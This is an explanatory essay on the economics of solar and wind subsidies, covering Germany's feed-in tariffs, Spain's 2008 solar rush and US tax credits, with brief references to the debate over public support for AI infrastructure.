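# Whether public subsidies for energy technologies paid back, and what that implies for AI policy

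## What would it mean for a subsidy to pay back?

Governments have subsidised solar and wind power on a large scale since the 1990s, mostly through guaranteed prices, tax reductions, grants and loan guarantees. Over the same period, both technologies went from niche products to leading sources of new generating capacity in many countries. The average cost of installing solar panels fell by 83% worldwide between 2010 and 2022, according to figures in *The Role of Industrial Policy in the Renewable Energy Sector* (Gerarden, Reguant and Xu, 2025).

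People who argue about public support for AI cite this record because it is a recent, expensive case of governments paying to bring a new technology to market, and because it can be read in opposite ways. In *The state is America’s biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it* (2026), the economist Mazzucato uses the carmaker Tesla and the bankrupt solar manufacturer Solyndra to argue that the public should hold a stake in what it funds, including AI. In *Time to pump the brakes on Big Tech’s AI boondoggle* (Blaze Media, 2025), the conservative commentator Daniel Horowitz likens AI to early wind and solar and concludes that an industry that needs special favours is not ready.

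Whether the energy subsidies paid back depends on whose costs and whose benefits are counted. It also depends on the type of subsidy, since each type puts the cost and the risk on different people.

### How the subsidies work and who pays for them

A feed-in tariff is a guaranteed price, usually above the market price, for each unit of renewable electricity over a fixed term such as 20 years. The owner of a solar roof or wind farm receives the tariff instead of the market price, so their income does not fall when power prices do. Germany and Spain pioneered these tariffs in the early 2000s and at times paid 40 to 60 US cents per kilowatt-hour for solar power, while wind earned around 10 cents in most of the EU. If the law funds the tariff through a surcharge on electricity bills, customers pay the difference between the tariff and the market price, including those who own no panels. Otherwise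 the treasury pays it. Either way, the payer takes on the price risk, because the difference grows when the market price drops.

Under a production tax credit, a plant sells its power at the market price, and the owner subtracts a fixed sum per unit generated from its tax bill. The American credit is 3.0 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and 2026 for wind farms that meet certain wage and apprenticeship rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Production Tax Credit*, and owners can claim it for about ten years. Because the credit is fixed, developers bear the risk of low power prices, although many hedge it with long-term contracts. Selling at market prices also gives them a reason to build where electricity is most valuable, as Gerarden and colleagues point out. However, the credit targets pollution poorly, because the rate is the same whether a wind farm displaces a lot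 of emissions or very few.

An investment tax credit covers part of the cost of construction, regardless of how much energy the project produces, so a badly sited solar farm earns as much credit per dollar of construction cost as a well-sited one. The owner claims the credit once. The current US credit covers 30% of the capital cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology-Neutral Clean Electricity Tax Credits Under the IRA and the OBBBA* lists bonuses, including 10 percentage points for domestic content and 10 or 20 for projects in low-income communities.

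Both credits cost the treasury money, mostly as tax that it never collects. Organizations that normally owe no federal income tax, such as local governments and non-profits, can take the credits as direct payments instead, according to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. In January 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that the two credits would add $308 billion to deficits from 2026 to 2035, as its *Business Tax Credits for Wind and Solar Power* reports. Congress cut the credits back later that year.

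A loan guarantee is a government promise to repay a lender if the borrower defaults. The lender faces less risk and so charges less interest. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee for AI infrastructure. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quotes her saying a guarantee "can really drop the cost of the financing", and she also said it lets a company borrow more on top of its own money. She soon withdrew the idea, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025).

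A guarantee costs the government little or nothing while borrowers repay, but a lot at once when one defaults. Suppose a government guarantees twenty loans of $50 million each, and two of the borrowers fail with assets worth half their debts. Taxpayers lose $50 million, or 5% of the $1 billion lent. The whole loss comes from two companies, and those are the two the public will hear about. Unless the contracts say otherwise, the government also gets no share of the profits of the eighteen that succeed.

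### Why economists sometimes favour a subsidy

The most familiar reason is pollution that nobody pays for. A coal plant's owner pays for the coal but not for the damage from the smoke, so fossil power looks cheaper than it is. The textbook remedy is a tax on emissions equal to the damage they do. A subsidy for clean power can replace that tax, but it usually works less well because it also makes electricity cheaper, so people use more of it. Gerarden and colleagues cite work by Severin Borenstein and Ryan Kellogg showing that the subsidy does better under some scenarios where households already pay more for electricity than it costs society to supply, as in many parts of the United States. A carbon tax would push those prices up further.

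Economists value avoided pollution using the social cost of carbon, the estimated money value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Because the damage stretches over many decades, the estimate discounts later harms to their present value (Gillingham and Stock, 2018). Hahn, Hendren and colleagues (2024), in *A Welfare Analysis of Policies Impacting Climate Change*, evaluate 96 American policies using $193 a tonne for emissions in 2020, a figure the US Environmental Protection Agency published in 2023. They also try $76, $337 and $1,367. Part of this spread comes from the discount rate: the $76 figure assumes 2.5% a year, the $193 figure 2% and the $337 figure 1.5%. The highest figure comes from a separate study by Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig. A policy that costs society $150 for each tonne avoided would cost more than the damage it prevents at $76 a tonne, but less at the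 three higher values.

A second reason is that knowledge leaks to rivals. A company that works out how to slice thinner silicon wafers pays for all its failed attempts, and then competitors hire its engineers or take its product apart. The company captures only part of the benefit, so it does less research than would be worthwhile for society as a whole. Economists call the benefit to others a spillover. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan found substantial spillovers from firms that received research grants from the US Department of Energy to firms that did not. Gerarden and colleagues, who review that study, judge that spillovers make a stronger case for funding research directly than for paying people to buy or manufacture panels.

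Some knowledge comes only from production. Learning by doing is the fall in a product's cost as producers gain experience from making more of it, and a simple curve describes it:

cost = c0 × (x/x0)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, c0 is the cost when cumulative production was x0, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

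Hahn and colleagues take b to be 0.319 for solar, 0.194 for wind and 0.421 for batteries, which gives learning rates of about 20%, 13% and 25%. At a rate of 20%, ten doublings cut the cost by about 89%, since 0.8^10 is about 0.107. At wind's lower rate, they cut it by about 74%.

Ten doublings is roughly a thousandfold increase in cumulative output, and each doubling takes as much production as everything that came before it. A subsidy therefore has much more effect early on. A modest one can pay for a whole doubling when an industry is tiny, but the same money hardly moves a large industry along the curve.

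The argument for subsidizing learning by doing rests on learning that reaches rivals and future customers without their paying for it. A firm that keeps everything it learns already has a reason to sell at a loss in the early years and earn the money back later. Gillingham and Stock write that learning shared more widely can justify policies "that a myopic calculation suggests have high costs". Hahn and colleagues describe the effect as moving the economy forward in time. A subsidy today makes prices fall sooner, which saves money for future buyers and persuades more of them to buy clean equipment. They assume that production experience causes costs to fall and that the whole industry shares the learning, and they acknowledge that this is an optimistic reading. Bigger factories, for instance, could also have lowered costs.

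Governments also justify subsidies on other grounds, chiefly jobs, national security and the hope of growing a cluster of domestic suppliers that make one another more productive. The evidence for these benefits is thin. Gerarden and colleagues found very little credible research on how large any cluster effect is in renewable energy, and none that quantified the security benefits.

### Four tests of payback

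The narrowest test is whether the government got its money back, through taxes on new activity, repaid loans or a share of the profits. Mazzucato has this test in mind when she complains that the American government took the loss on Solyndra but gained nothing from Tesla's success. Feed-in tariffs and tax credits will rarely pass it, and governments did not adopt them to recover their money. Even the climate benefit brings in very little revenue. Hahn and colleagues assume that 15% of the damage from carbon emissions falls on the United States, that half of this is lost productivity, and that the government collects about a quarter of that half in tax. On those assumptions, the treasury gets back just under 2% of the value of each tonne avoided, or less than $4 when a tonne is worth $193.

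A second test is whether the subsidy left the subsidising country as a whole better off. This means adding up residents' gains from lower prices, cleaner air and higher profits, then subtracting what residents paid. Gains and losses within the country offset each other, so the total can hide large transfers. If new wind farms push down the market price of electricity, customers gain and the owners of older power stations lose. In several of the European studies that Gerarden and colleagues review, consumers could be better off even after paying for the subsidies, and traditional power producers lost the most.

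World welfare is a broader test, and it can give a very different answer because carbon dioxide does damage everywhere and solar panels are cheap to ship. *Green Industrial Policy in a Globalized Economy* (Hong, 2025) models the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 American law that subsidised both clean power and the factories that make the equipment. In the model, a subsidy for generating clean power draws in imported equipment and raises world welfare more than American welfare. A subsidy for making the equipment keeps more of the learning in America and raises American welfare more than world welfare. Hong puts the effect of the whole act at 0.05% of American welfare and 0.03% of world welfare.

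The last test is whether the subsidised firms survived. It is the easiest to apply, since anyone can look up a bankruptcy, but the least informative about welfare. Horowitz applies a version of this test to AI when he argues that a technology as good as its backers claim should thrive without help.

The verdict on German solar policy depends heavily on which of these tests is used. SolarWorld, the last major solar manufacturer in the EU, became insolvent, and by 2023 roughly 80% of the world's capacity for making solar panels was in China. Judged by the survival of its manufacturers, the policy failed. But in Todd Gerarden's model of how panel makers around the world responded to Germany's tariffs, they improved their products, which led people to install more solar panels between 2010 and 2015 than they otherwise would have. Of that extra adoption, 88% took place outside Germany. Gerarden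 and colleagues caution that this is not a direct measure of welfare. Still, those panels lowered costs for foreign buyers and cut pollution, which counts in the programme's favour on the world test but much less on the German one.

Protection for a domestic industry can produce the opposite pattern, in which firms gain but the country as a whole loses. American manufacturers benefited most from the US tariffs imposed on Chinese solar products from 2012. Sébastien Houde and Wenjun Wang studied the residential market up to 2018 and found that the manufacturers' gains were negligible compared with the harm to American consumers. The tariffs reduced both American and world welfare.

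These tests can also conflict because knowledge leaks, which is one of the main arguments for subsidies. When more knowledge leaks abroad, a programme is likely to do more good for the world, but the domestic firms that the government hoped to build up may struggle more.

### What a tonne of avoided carbon costs

Each of these tests requires a guess about what would have happened without the subsidy. Additionality is the share of the subsidised activity that would not have happened otherwise. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that investment in wind and solar power from 2024 to 2026 would be about one-third lower without the two American tax credits, which implies an additionality of about one-third.

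Subsidy money that goes to people who would have bought the technology anyway makes them better off by the amount they receive, but it doesn't reduce emissions. Studies treat this money differently, so "cost per tonne" has at least three meanings, which Hahn and colleagues distinguish.

The resource cost per tonne is the extra cost of making and running the cleaner product instead of the alternative, divided by the tonnes of carbon dioxide it avoids. It doesn't depend on who pays, so a programme that spends $1 million to cause one extra purchase has the same resource cost per tonne as one that spends $1.

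The government cost per tonne is net public spending divided by tonnes of emissions avoided. It includes every payment to people who would have bought anyway, so it rises steeply when additionality is low.

The social cost per tonne starts from government spending and subtracts all the benefits other than lower carbon emissions, such as cleaner local air and the value of the payments to the people who receive them. (It is a different thing from the social cost of carbon, which measures the damage that a tonne does.)

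For American rebates on energy-efficient appliances, the estimated cost runs from −$2 to $474 a tonne, depending on how cost is defined. The resource cost is negative because the energy savings more than cover the appliance's higher price. The government cost is $474 because most of the money goes to people who would have bought the appliance anyway. The social cost lies in between. Comparisons across studies can easily mix these definitions. Hahn and colleagues point out that Gillingham and Stock's widely used compilation of estimates gives the resource cost for the best policy, a nudge to save energy, but the government cost for residential solar, one of the worst.

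### The marginal value of public funds

Hahn and colleagues compare policies using the marginal value of public funds (MVPF), which is a policy's benefits to everyone counted, divided by its net cost to the government. A plain cash gift scores 1, because a dollar of spending gives somebody a dollar. They estimate that American wind credits and residential solar subsidies generally score above 2. A policy would pass the treasury's test if it raised enough tax revenue to cover its whole cost, making its net cost zero and its MVPF infinite.

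To see how the ratio works, suppose a government spends $100 million on a subsidy for rooftop solar panels, with no other effect on its budget. Of this, $60 million goes to people who would have bought panels anyway, so it is worth the full $60 million to them. The other $40 million goes to people who buy only because of the subsidy, and it is worth $20 million to them. Some of them needed nearly all of the subsidy to make panels worthwhile, so they gain little. Others needed only a small part of it and gain the rest. The extra panels avoid $90 million of climate damage. They may also produce $60 million of learning benefits, mainly as lower prices for later buyers.

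| Benefits counted | Total benefits | Net cost | MVPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world, without learning | 60 + 20 + 90 = $170m | $100m | 1.7 |
| Whole world, with learning | 60 + 20 + 90 + 60 = $230m | $100m | 2.3 |
| Subsidising country only, without learning | 60 + 20 + 9 = $89m | $100m | 0.89 |

The last row assumes that only a tenth of the climate benefit, $9 million, falls within the subsidising country. The programme is the same in every row. Someone who counts benefits worldwide and believes in learning by doing would find $2.30 of benefit for each dollar spent, while someone who counts only domestic benefits and doubts the learning would find a loss.

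In the same case, the government's cost per tonne is a misleading measure of whether the programme paid back. At $193 of damage a tonne, the $90 million of avoided damage corresponds to about 466,000 tonnes. The social cost is about $43 a tonne, far below $193, because it excludes the $80 million of spending that ended up as a benefit to buyers. Including that $80 million gives the government cost of about $214 a tonne, which makes the programme look like a failure.

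For a small increase in an existing subsidy, Hahn and colleagues derive a formula that makes the moving parts visible. Leaving learning aside, and assuming competitive markets:

MVPF = [1 + (V/p)(−ε)] / [1 + (τ/p)(−ε)]

In this formula, p is the price that buyers pay, V is the value of the pollution that one unit avoids, τ is the subsidy already in place, and ε is the price elasticity of demand, a negative number that measures how strongly purchases respond to price. The 1 in the numerator is the dollar that existing buyers receive, and the 1 in the denominator is the cost of giving it to them. If nobody responds to the subsidy, ε is zero and the ratio is 1, the same as for a cash gift. If buyers do respond, the ratio is above 1 as long as V is larger than τ. When τ equals V, the ratio returns to 1, and increasing the subsidy further is no better than handing out cash. Learning benefits add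 to the numerator.

A programme that scores above 1 may still not be worth having, because raising a dollar in tax can cost people more than a dollar. Hahn and colleagues cite estimates that each dollar raised from the highest earners costs people roughly $1.50 to $2 in lost welfare, against about $1 for the lowest earners. If the invented programme were funded by a tax that costs people $1.80 per dollar raised, it would leave society worse off at a ratio of 1.7 and better off at 2.3. This comparison values a dollar equally for everyone, which a government may not do. If it placed no value on the $60 million that went to people who would have bought panels anyway, the benefits in the first row would drop to $110 million and the ratio to 1.1.

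The domestic result also depends on which country receives the learning benefits. With $89 million of benefits at home, the subsidising country is $11 million short of breaking even. It would break even if its own residents received a little under a fifth of the $60 million in learning benefits, for example by buying cheaper panels a few years later.

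## Did Germany get its money's worth from subsidising solar power?

Germany subsidised solar power on a large scale while panels were still very expensive, and promised to keep paying for each installation for 20 years. Critics had added up the cost by 2009. Panels became cheaper for later buyers over the following decade, which may be the main benefit of the subsidies.

### From the 2000 law to the federal budget

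A 1991 law required German grid operators to buy renewable power at 90% of the retail price. Those payments fell with electricity prices after Europe opened its power markets to competition in 1998, so the Renewable Energy Sources Act of April 2000 replaced them with fixed feed-in tariffs, usually guaranteed for 20 years. A new solar roof earned 50.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2000 and 54.5 cents in 2005, according to *Die ökonomischen Wirkungen der Förderung Erneuerbarer Energien* (Frondel, Ritter and Vance, 2009). Onshore wind earned about 9 cents, and conventional power cost roughly 2 to 7 cents to generate.

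The rate for new solar roofs normally fell by 5% a year, but parliament raised it in 2004 and installations rose sharply. Germany's solar capacity grew from about 100 megawatts in 2000 to 5,311 in 2008. In 2008, solar supplied only 0.6% of the country's electricity, but owners of solar installations received a quarter of that year's €9 billion in tariff payments.

The boom came when panel prices began to drop faster than the tariff. Anyone who connected rooftop panels in 2009 could lock in 43 cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years. By 2012 Germany had 32,411 megawatts of solar capacity, about twice as much as Italy in second place, according to RWI, the economic research institute where Frondel and his co-authors worked.

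The government responded by cutting the rates for new installations by 16% in 2010 and planning a further cut of more than 10% for 2011, as Lechtenböhmer and Samadi describe in *Brief Analysis on the Current Debate about Costs and Benefits* (2010). It also made each year's cut steeper if too many systems had been installed the year before. Households rushed to install panels in July 2012, before another large cut that year took effect. The rate for small roofs fell from about 20 cents that year to about 7 cents by 2021, von Ditfurth and Rausch report in *How Cost-Effective Were Subsidies for Solar Energy in Germany?* (2025). These cuts did not apply to roofs that already had a tariff, so the systems installed in each year of the boom added two decades of payments.

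Electricity customers covered the cost through a surcharge on their bills until 2022, when the government abolished it and moved the cost to the federal budget. Many electricity-intensive companies paid a reduced rate, so households and other firms paid more. The surcharge rose from 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2008 to 2.05 cents in 2010. Lechtenböhmer and Samadi expected it to stay near 3 cents for some years and then fall, but it reached almost 7 cents in 2017.

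In *EEG financing requirements 2026* (2025), the grid operators forecast a federal cost of €16.152 billion for 2026, before subtracting the €1.586 billion they expected to have in the account at the end of 2025. This covers all supported renewables, not just solar. By November 2026, the year's cost looked likely to be €4.2 billion lower than in 2025 (*4,2 Milliarden Euro weniger Haushaltsbelastung durch EEG-Anlagen als 2025*, 2026). For 2027, the operators forecast a higher cost of €17.524 billion (*Germany forecasts €17.5 billion in EEG funding needs for 2027*, 2026). Some of this money still goes to owners of solar systems installed during the boom years, such as those who installed rooftop panels in 2009 and will receive 43 cents per kilowatt-hour until 2029.

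New small rooftop solar installations may also keep a guaranteed payment. In November 2026 the Social Democrats said the governing coalition had agreed to keep it for installations of up to 25 kilowatts, but their conservative partners said there was no final deal, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Small rooftop solar to keep guaranteed feed-in payments under tentative coalition deal* (2026).

### How much the panels cost

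The best-known case that the policy failed comes from Frondel and colleagues. For each year's installations, they subtract the market price of electricity from the tariff, multiply the difference by the panels' expected output, and add up the results over 20 years. Owners of rooftop panels installed in 2008 received 46.75 cents per kilowatt-hour when the market price was 4.93 cents, so customers paid 41.82 cents extra in the first year. The gap narrows in later years because they assume that market prices rise. By their estimate, the 2008 installations alone cost customers an extra €8.4 billion over 20 years, in 2007 prices.

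By this method, the panels installed from 2000 to 2010 would cost €53.3 billion more than their electricity was worth. For wind turbines installed in the same years, the excess would be €11.7 billion to €20.5 billion, depending on how long each one kept its higher starting rate. The turbines built up to 2008 would also generate nearly nine times as much electricity while subsidised as the panels built over the same period.

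*Economic Impacts from the Promotion of Renewable Energy Technologies* (Frondel, Ritter and colleagues, 2010), the journal version of the study, condemns the policy for "massive expenditures that show little long-term promise for stimulating the economy" and puts the cost of solar at €65.5 billion. RWI soon raised the estimate again, to about €85 billion, as installations kept exceeding forecasts.

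Lechtenböhmer and Samadi, of the Wuppertal Institute, checked the €65.5 billion figure line by line in a reply commissioned by the German Renewable Energies Agency. They made these adjustments, in billions of euros at 2007 prices:

| Adjustment | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | | 65.5 |
| Larger installations earn lower tariffs | −2.6 | 62.9 |
| The estimate overstated the output of the 2007 installations | −2.9 | 60.1 |
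| Panels produce less as they age | −1.0 | 59.1 |
| Payments run slightly longer, and the grid and administration cost money | +2.7 | 61.8 |
| Solar power lowers the wholesale price of electricity | −3.4 | 58.4 |
| Panels keep working after the tariff ends | −3.7 | 54.7 |
| Discounting of future payments at 3% a year | −8.7 | 46.0 |

The first four adjustments fix errors and omissions, and together they change the total by only 6%. The wholesale price effect is more debatable. When solar output is high, the most expensive power stations don't need to run, which lowers the price of all electricity on the exchange. As Lechtenböhmer and Samadi themselves point out, the lower price only moves money from other generators to customers. The largest adjustment, discounting, is standard practice, but it doesn't reduce what anyone pays.

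Even a reply sympathetic to the programme put the cost of the panels installed by 2010 at about €46 billion. Germany did not lose all of that, because wherever a tariff paid more than it cost to buy and run the panels, the extra went to roof owners, installers and manufacturers, many of them German. The programme still transferred a lot of money from electricity customers to owners of suitable roofs.

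### What the carbon savings were worth

Frondel and colleagues estimate that each kilowatt-hour of solar power replaced a mix of gas and coal power that would have emitted 0.584 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Dividing solar's extra cost of 41.82 cents per kilowatt-hour by that amount gives a cost of €716 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. For wind, they get €54. Companies in the European Union's emissions trading system could buy a permit to emit a tonne for less than €30.

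The €716 figure is on the high side because it uses the first year's subsidy, the largest of the 20. Dividing the study's 20-year cost for the 2008 panels by their output over the same period gives about €550 a tonne. Hahn and colleagues tried four values for the social cost of carbon, and only the highest would justify the programme on its direct carbon savings.

The critics also argued that the subsidies did not reduce carbon emissions. Europe's emissions trading system caps total emissions from power stations and heavy industry. If solar panels displace German coal, German utilities need fewer permits, the price of permits falls, and other companies buy them and emit the carbon instead. Frondel and colleagues cite a model by Thure Traber and Claudia Kemfert in which the German tariffs lowered the permit price by 15% and left European emissions almost unchanged.

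In reply, Lechtenböhmer and Samadi point out that politicians choose the cap. The European Union set its cap for the years from 2013 alongside a renewable energy target, and they think a cap that tight would have been politically impossible without the expected growth in wind and solar. Frondel and colleagues accept the principle in a footnote, but say the earlier caps were set with little or no regard to renewables. The direct savings were therefore probably smaller than those assumed in the €716 figure, at least for the early years, and may have been close to zero. But the cap doesn't affect emissions in China, India or the United States, where people could also buy the cheaper panels.

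In a 2012 column for Project Syndicate, the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg put the cost of German solar subsidies at more than $130 billion, and the cost per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided at about $1,000. He calculated that the subsidies would delay global warming by 23 hours by the end of the century. His figures imply a somewhat lower cost per tonne of about $810, which is $130 billion divided by 8 million tonnes a year over 20 years.

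The 23-hour figure is a poor measure of value for money, because almost any single national programme has a tiny effect on global temperature, even one that avoids carbon very cheaply. The cost per tonne is a stronger criticism, but Lomborg's figure, like RWI's, counts only the carbon avoided by panels on German roofs. It leaves out the benefit of making panels cheaper elsewhere.

### Jobs and the German panel makers

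Supporters of the tariffs also promised jobs. Frondel and colleagues divided the €8.4 billion cost of the 2008 installations by the 48,000 people who worked in the solar industry that year, and got a subsidy of €175,000 per job. (Lomborg gives the same number in dollars, although €175,000 was then worth about $240,000.)

In *Photovoltaics in Germany* (energynumbers.info, 2010), Andrew Smith objects that the critics count the full cost of the subsidy twice, once against jobs and again against carbon savings. He is right that the money bought both, so each ratio overstates the cost of the benefit it measures. However, he treats the €8.4 billion as one year's spending, when it is 20 years of payments for panels installed in one year. The €175,000 is best read as the long-run cost of supporting one person's work for one year, which is very expensive even if part of it paid for other benefits.

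The figure also excludes jobs lost elsewhere because customers with higher electricity bills had less to spend on other things. Several studies that Frondel and colleagues cite found that the net effect on employment was close to zero or turned negative over time. A study for the environment ministry forecast a net gain of more than 56,000 jobs from 2020, provided that German companies exported successfully.

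In 2010 it still seemed possible that the subsidies had paid off for German industry. Smith called the feed-in tariffs a successful investment in that industry, noting that a German company, Q-Cells, had become the world's largest solar manufacturer in 2008. Q-Cells filed for insolvency in April 2012, and SolarWorld, another German manufacturer, did so in May 2017. Both had struggled to compete with cheaper panels from China, where manufacturers also had government support.

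The tariff itself did nothing to keep production in Germany, since it paid the same for power from any panel, wherever it was made. Imports already met almost half of German demand for solar cells in 2006 and 2007. They gave German buyers cheaper panels, but the policy did not build the lasting export industry that Smith thought it had created. Events have supported this criticism of the programme more clearly than any other.

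### Did early buyers pay for everyone else's cheap panels?

The defence of the programme depends mainly on learning by doing. Lechtenböhmer and Samadi argue that a carbon price alone would never have started that learning. If a permit costs €30, no company will pay hundreds of euros to avoid emitting a tonne of CO2 just to gain knowledge that its competitors will share. On this view, the German tariffs look expensive because Germany paid for panels when they were still expensive.

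Frondel and colleagues thought funding research would have been better than subsidising installation. In 2007 Germany spent €211 million on renewable energy research, less than 3% of what it paid in tariffs, so doubling the research budget would have added little to total spending. They also worried that high tariffs encouraged people to install existing technology quickly instead of waiting for something better. They considered thin-film panels economically superior, but conventional silicon panels went on to dominate the market. Lechtenböhmer and Samadi answer that some problems only appear when a technology is widely used, and that governments often cut research budgets when their priorities change. These arguments support spending on both research and installation, but Germany spent far more on installation.

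Nobody knows precisely what the learning was worth. *The cost effectiveness of solar PV deployment subsidies*, a working paper on the German and Spanish tariffs, tried to value four benefits and found useful estimates for only two, carbon and jobs. But a rough calculation shows how large the learning benefit would have to be for the subsidies to break even.

By RWI's 2009 figures, the panels installed from 2000 to 2010 would avoid about 97 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, ignoring the emissions cap. At €200 a tonne, that is worth about €19 billion. To break even, the programme would need other benefits worth the remaining €34 billion of its €53.3 billion cost. Smith put the world solar market at about €28 billion in 2009. If it had stayed that size for ten years, and buyers would have paid 12% more without Germany's programme, they would have saved about €34 billion.

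The market in fact grew a great deal, so a smaller effect on prices would have been enough. Counting cleaner air and roof owners' profits would reduce the required effect further. Germany's programme therefore passes the world welfare test if it caused even a modest part of the later fall in prices. The case for Germany alone is much harder to make, because most of the extra adoption took place abroad, as Gerarden found.

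Wand and Leuthold (2011), in *Feed-in tariffs for photovoltaics*, built learning into a model of the German programme, covering small rooftop systems installed between 2009 and 2030. They weighed the benefits of learning and avoided environmental damage against the social cost of promoting the panels. Their results range from a net cost of €2.014 billion in a "business as usual" scenario to a net benefit of €7.586 billion in an optimistic one.

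Much of the gap comes from how fast solar becomes cheaper and more widespread. Wand and Leuthold noted that the business-as-usual scenario had underestimated the fall in prices, while the optimistic scenario matched recent prices and tariffs. Prices then kept falling, which makes the pessimistic end of the range look less likely. But the fall in prices counts in the programme's favour only if the subsidy helped cause it. If prices would have fallen just as fast anyway, Germany would have done better to wait and buy later. The model also starts in 2009, so it leaves out the most expensive years.

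### The same roofs for less money

Germany could also have overpaid for panels that were worth having. To test this, von Ditfurth and Rausch asked whether a tariff paid out over 20 years is a cost-effective way to persuade a homeowner to spend thousands of euros today. They used official records of household solar systems installed from 2012 to 2021, excluding those with batteries and those of 15 kilowatts or more.

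In von Ditfurth and Rausch's model, a household decides each month whether to buy a solar system or wait. A household that waits can buy cheaper panels but gets a lower tariff. The researchers estimate how much households value future payments by comparing how purchases respond to changes in those payments and in upfront prices. The July 2012 rush helps with this estimate because households were responding to a tariff cut they could see coming.

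Homeowners valued a euro of future benefits at only 67 cents. They behaved as if they faced a real interest rate of 8.66% a year, when market rates were around 2% to 3%. The estimate is fairly uncertain, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, but it is in line with an earlier Belgian study that found households valued a future euro at about 50 cents.

Households discounted future tariff payments at a much higher rate than the government paid to borrow. The tariffs for these systems cost €7.5 billion when discounted at 2%, but were worth only €4.8 billion to households at their own discount rate. An upfront grant of €4.8 billion would therefore have led to the same number of installations and saved €2.7 billion, or 36%.

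This calculation leaves out a drawback of grants. Like the American investment tax credit, they pay the same however little electricity the panels produce. Some of the €2.7 billion is also a transfer rather than a loss. If homeowners undervalue future payments, they still receive them in full, at the expense of customers and taxpayers.

Renters got less out of the programme. From 2017 the government offered landlords an extra subsidy for selling solar power to their tenants, but the rules required landlords to supply all of a tenant's electricity, including what the panels couldn't provide. Von Ditfurth and Rausch estimate that the administrative burden used up 22.5% of the benefits of a typical system, or about €2,240. Very few landlords took part, although about half of German households rent.

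The 36% measures waste in the design of the subsidy, not whether the programme as a whole paid back. The calculation compares two ways of getting the same panels onto the same roofs, so the carbon savings and any effect on world prices are the same in both cases and cancel out. A programme could waste a third of its money and still be worth far more than it cost, and eliminating the waste wouldn't guarantee that the panels were worth buying. The €7.5 billion covers only small household systems from 2012 onwards, after the highest tariffs had ended. Most of the money in dispute between RWI and its critics went to earlier and often larger installations, whose owners may have discounted the future differently.

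## Why did Spain and Ontario retreat from their renewable subsidies?

Spain and the Canadian province of Ontario both adopted the basic German design, a fixed price guaranteed for 20 years or more, and both gave it up within about a decade. Spain also cut the payments it had promised to plants that were already running, and investors are still pursuing Spain through foreign courts. Ontario stopped offering new contracts but kept paying plants already in operation.

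### How an open-ended tariff sets off a rush

Under a feed-in tariff with no volume limit, the government sets the price and developers decide how much to build. Officials usually set the price to cover a typical plant's costs plus a reasonable profit. If plants then become cheaper and the tariff stays the same, the profit grows.

Suppose the tariff is 44 cents per kilowatt-hour, about what Spain paid small solar plants in 2007, and each kilowatt of panels produces 1,300 kilowatt-hours a year, a typical Spanish yield. The owner earns €572 a year per kilowatt. If the panels cost €7,000 per kilowatt to install, the return is about 6.5% a year over 25 years, ignoring running costs. If the cost falls to €5,000, the return rises to about 10.5%. At that cost, a tariff of 31 cents would give the original return, so the other 13 cents is extra profit.

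The extra profit attracts more developers, and banks lend to them readily because the law guarantees the income. Because the price is fixed, new supply doesn't push it down as it would in an ordinary market, so the boom continues until the government steps in. But new rules take months to write, and anyone who hears that a cut is coming has a reason to finish before it arrives, since each plant that makes the deadline keeps the old price for decades. A deadline can therefore cause a rush even when costs are not falling, as it did among German households in July 2012.

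### Spain builds nine times its target

Spain's 2007 rules offered plant owners either a fixed tariff, which rose with inflation, or a premium on top of the market price. The government wanted 400 megawatts of solar panels by 2010. It planned to have 129 megawatts by the end of 2007 but got 720, according to official figures in the National Academies' *Financing Solar in Hard Times* (2009).

The government announced in September 2007 that Spain was already 85% of the way to the target. Under the 2007 decree, this gave developers 12 months to complete as many qualifying plants as they could. IJGlobal's *The cost of del sol?* reported at the time that developers were hurrying to finish plants before September 2008.

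Spain's energy regulator estimated that 3,100 megawatts of solar capacity were connected from January to November 2008, bringing the total to about 3,750 megawatts, according to Greentech Media's *Spain installed more than 3GW of solar in 2008*. A later count in Greentech Media's *Spain's renewable energy odyssey* is lower, at just over 2,600 megawatts for the year, which was still about half of the solar capacity installed worldwide in 2008. New rules that took effect at the end of September cut the tariff for new plants by about 30% and limited how much could be built each year, according to IJGlobal's *Setting sun*.

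The plants that met the deadline were owed the old tariff. In 2009 the solar industry received more than €2.6 billion for supplying 2% of Spain's electricity, while wind received €600 million for 18%, according to IISD's *Fiscal deficit forces Spain to slash renewable energy subsidies*. Solar received almost 40 times as much per unit of electricity.

Electricity customers were supposed to cover these costs through network charges, but the government kept those charges too low. The shortfall, known as the tariff deficit, built up as a debt for customers to repay later and reached €25.5 billion by the end of 2012. The European Environment Agency's *Case study Spain* attributes it mainly to regulated prices that did not reflect the cost of generation. Solar subsidies added a large fixed cost to a system that was already running a deficit. The Madrid consultancy Afi calculated in 2013 that closing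 the annual gap would take a 10% rise in electricity prices for every customer, before paying off any of the accumulated debt.

### Cutting payments to plants already built

Spain's government chose to cut what it paid instead of charging customers the full cost. In July 2010 it agreed with the wind industry to reduce premiums by 35% until 2013. Solar owners resisted, and at the end of the year the government limited the hours for which existing solar plants could claim the tariff. It suspended the scheme for new plants in January 2012, and in 2013 it abolished the old tariffs for everyone.

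The replacement scheme guaranteed a rate of return instead of a price. The government sorts plants into standard types and estimates what each type costs and earns over its life. It then adds enough to bring the return to 7.398% a year before tax for plants from the old scheme. *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1235* (2025) explains that the government pays only for a set number of hours and can revise the terms every six years. Under the 2007 rules, each plant's terms had stayed fixed apart from the link to inflation.

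Removing the old premiums was expected to save €1.5 billion a year, when the annual tariff deficit was about €4.5 billion, according to Enerdata's *Spain adopts energy reform and removes renewable feed-in tariffs*. Funcas' *Spanish electricity market reform* later concluded that the reforms, which also included new taxes and other cuts, had resolved the deficit.

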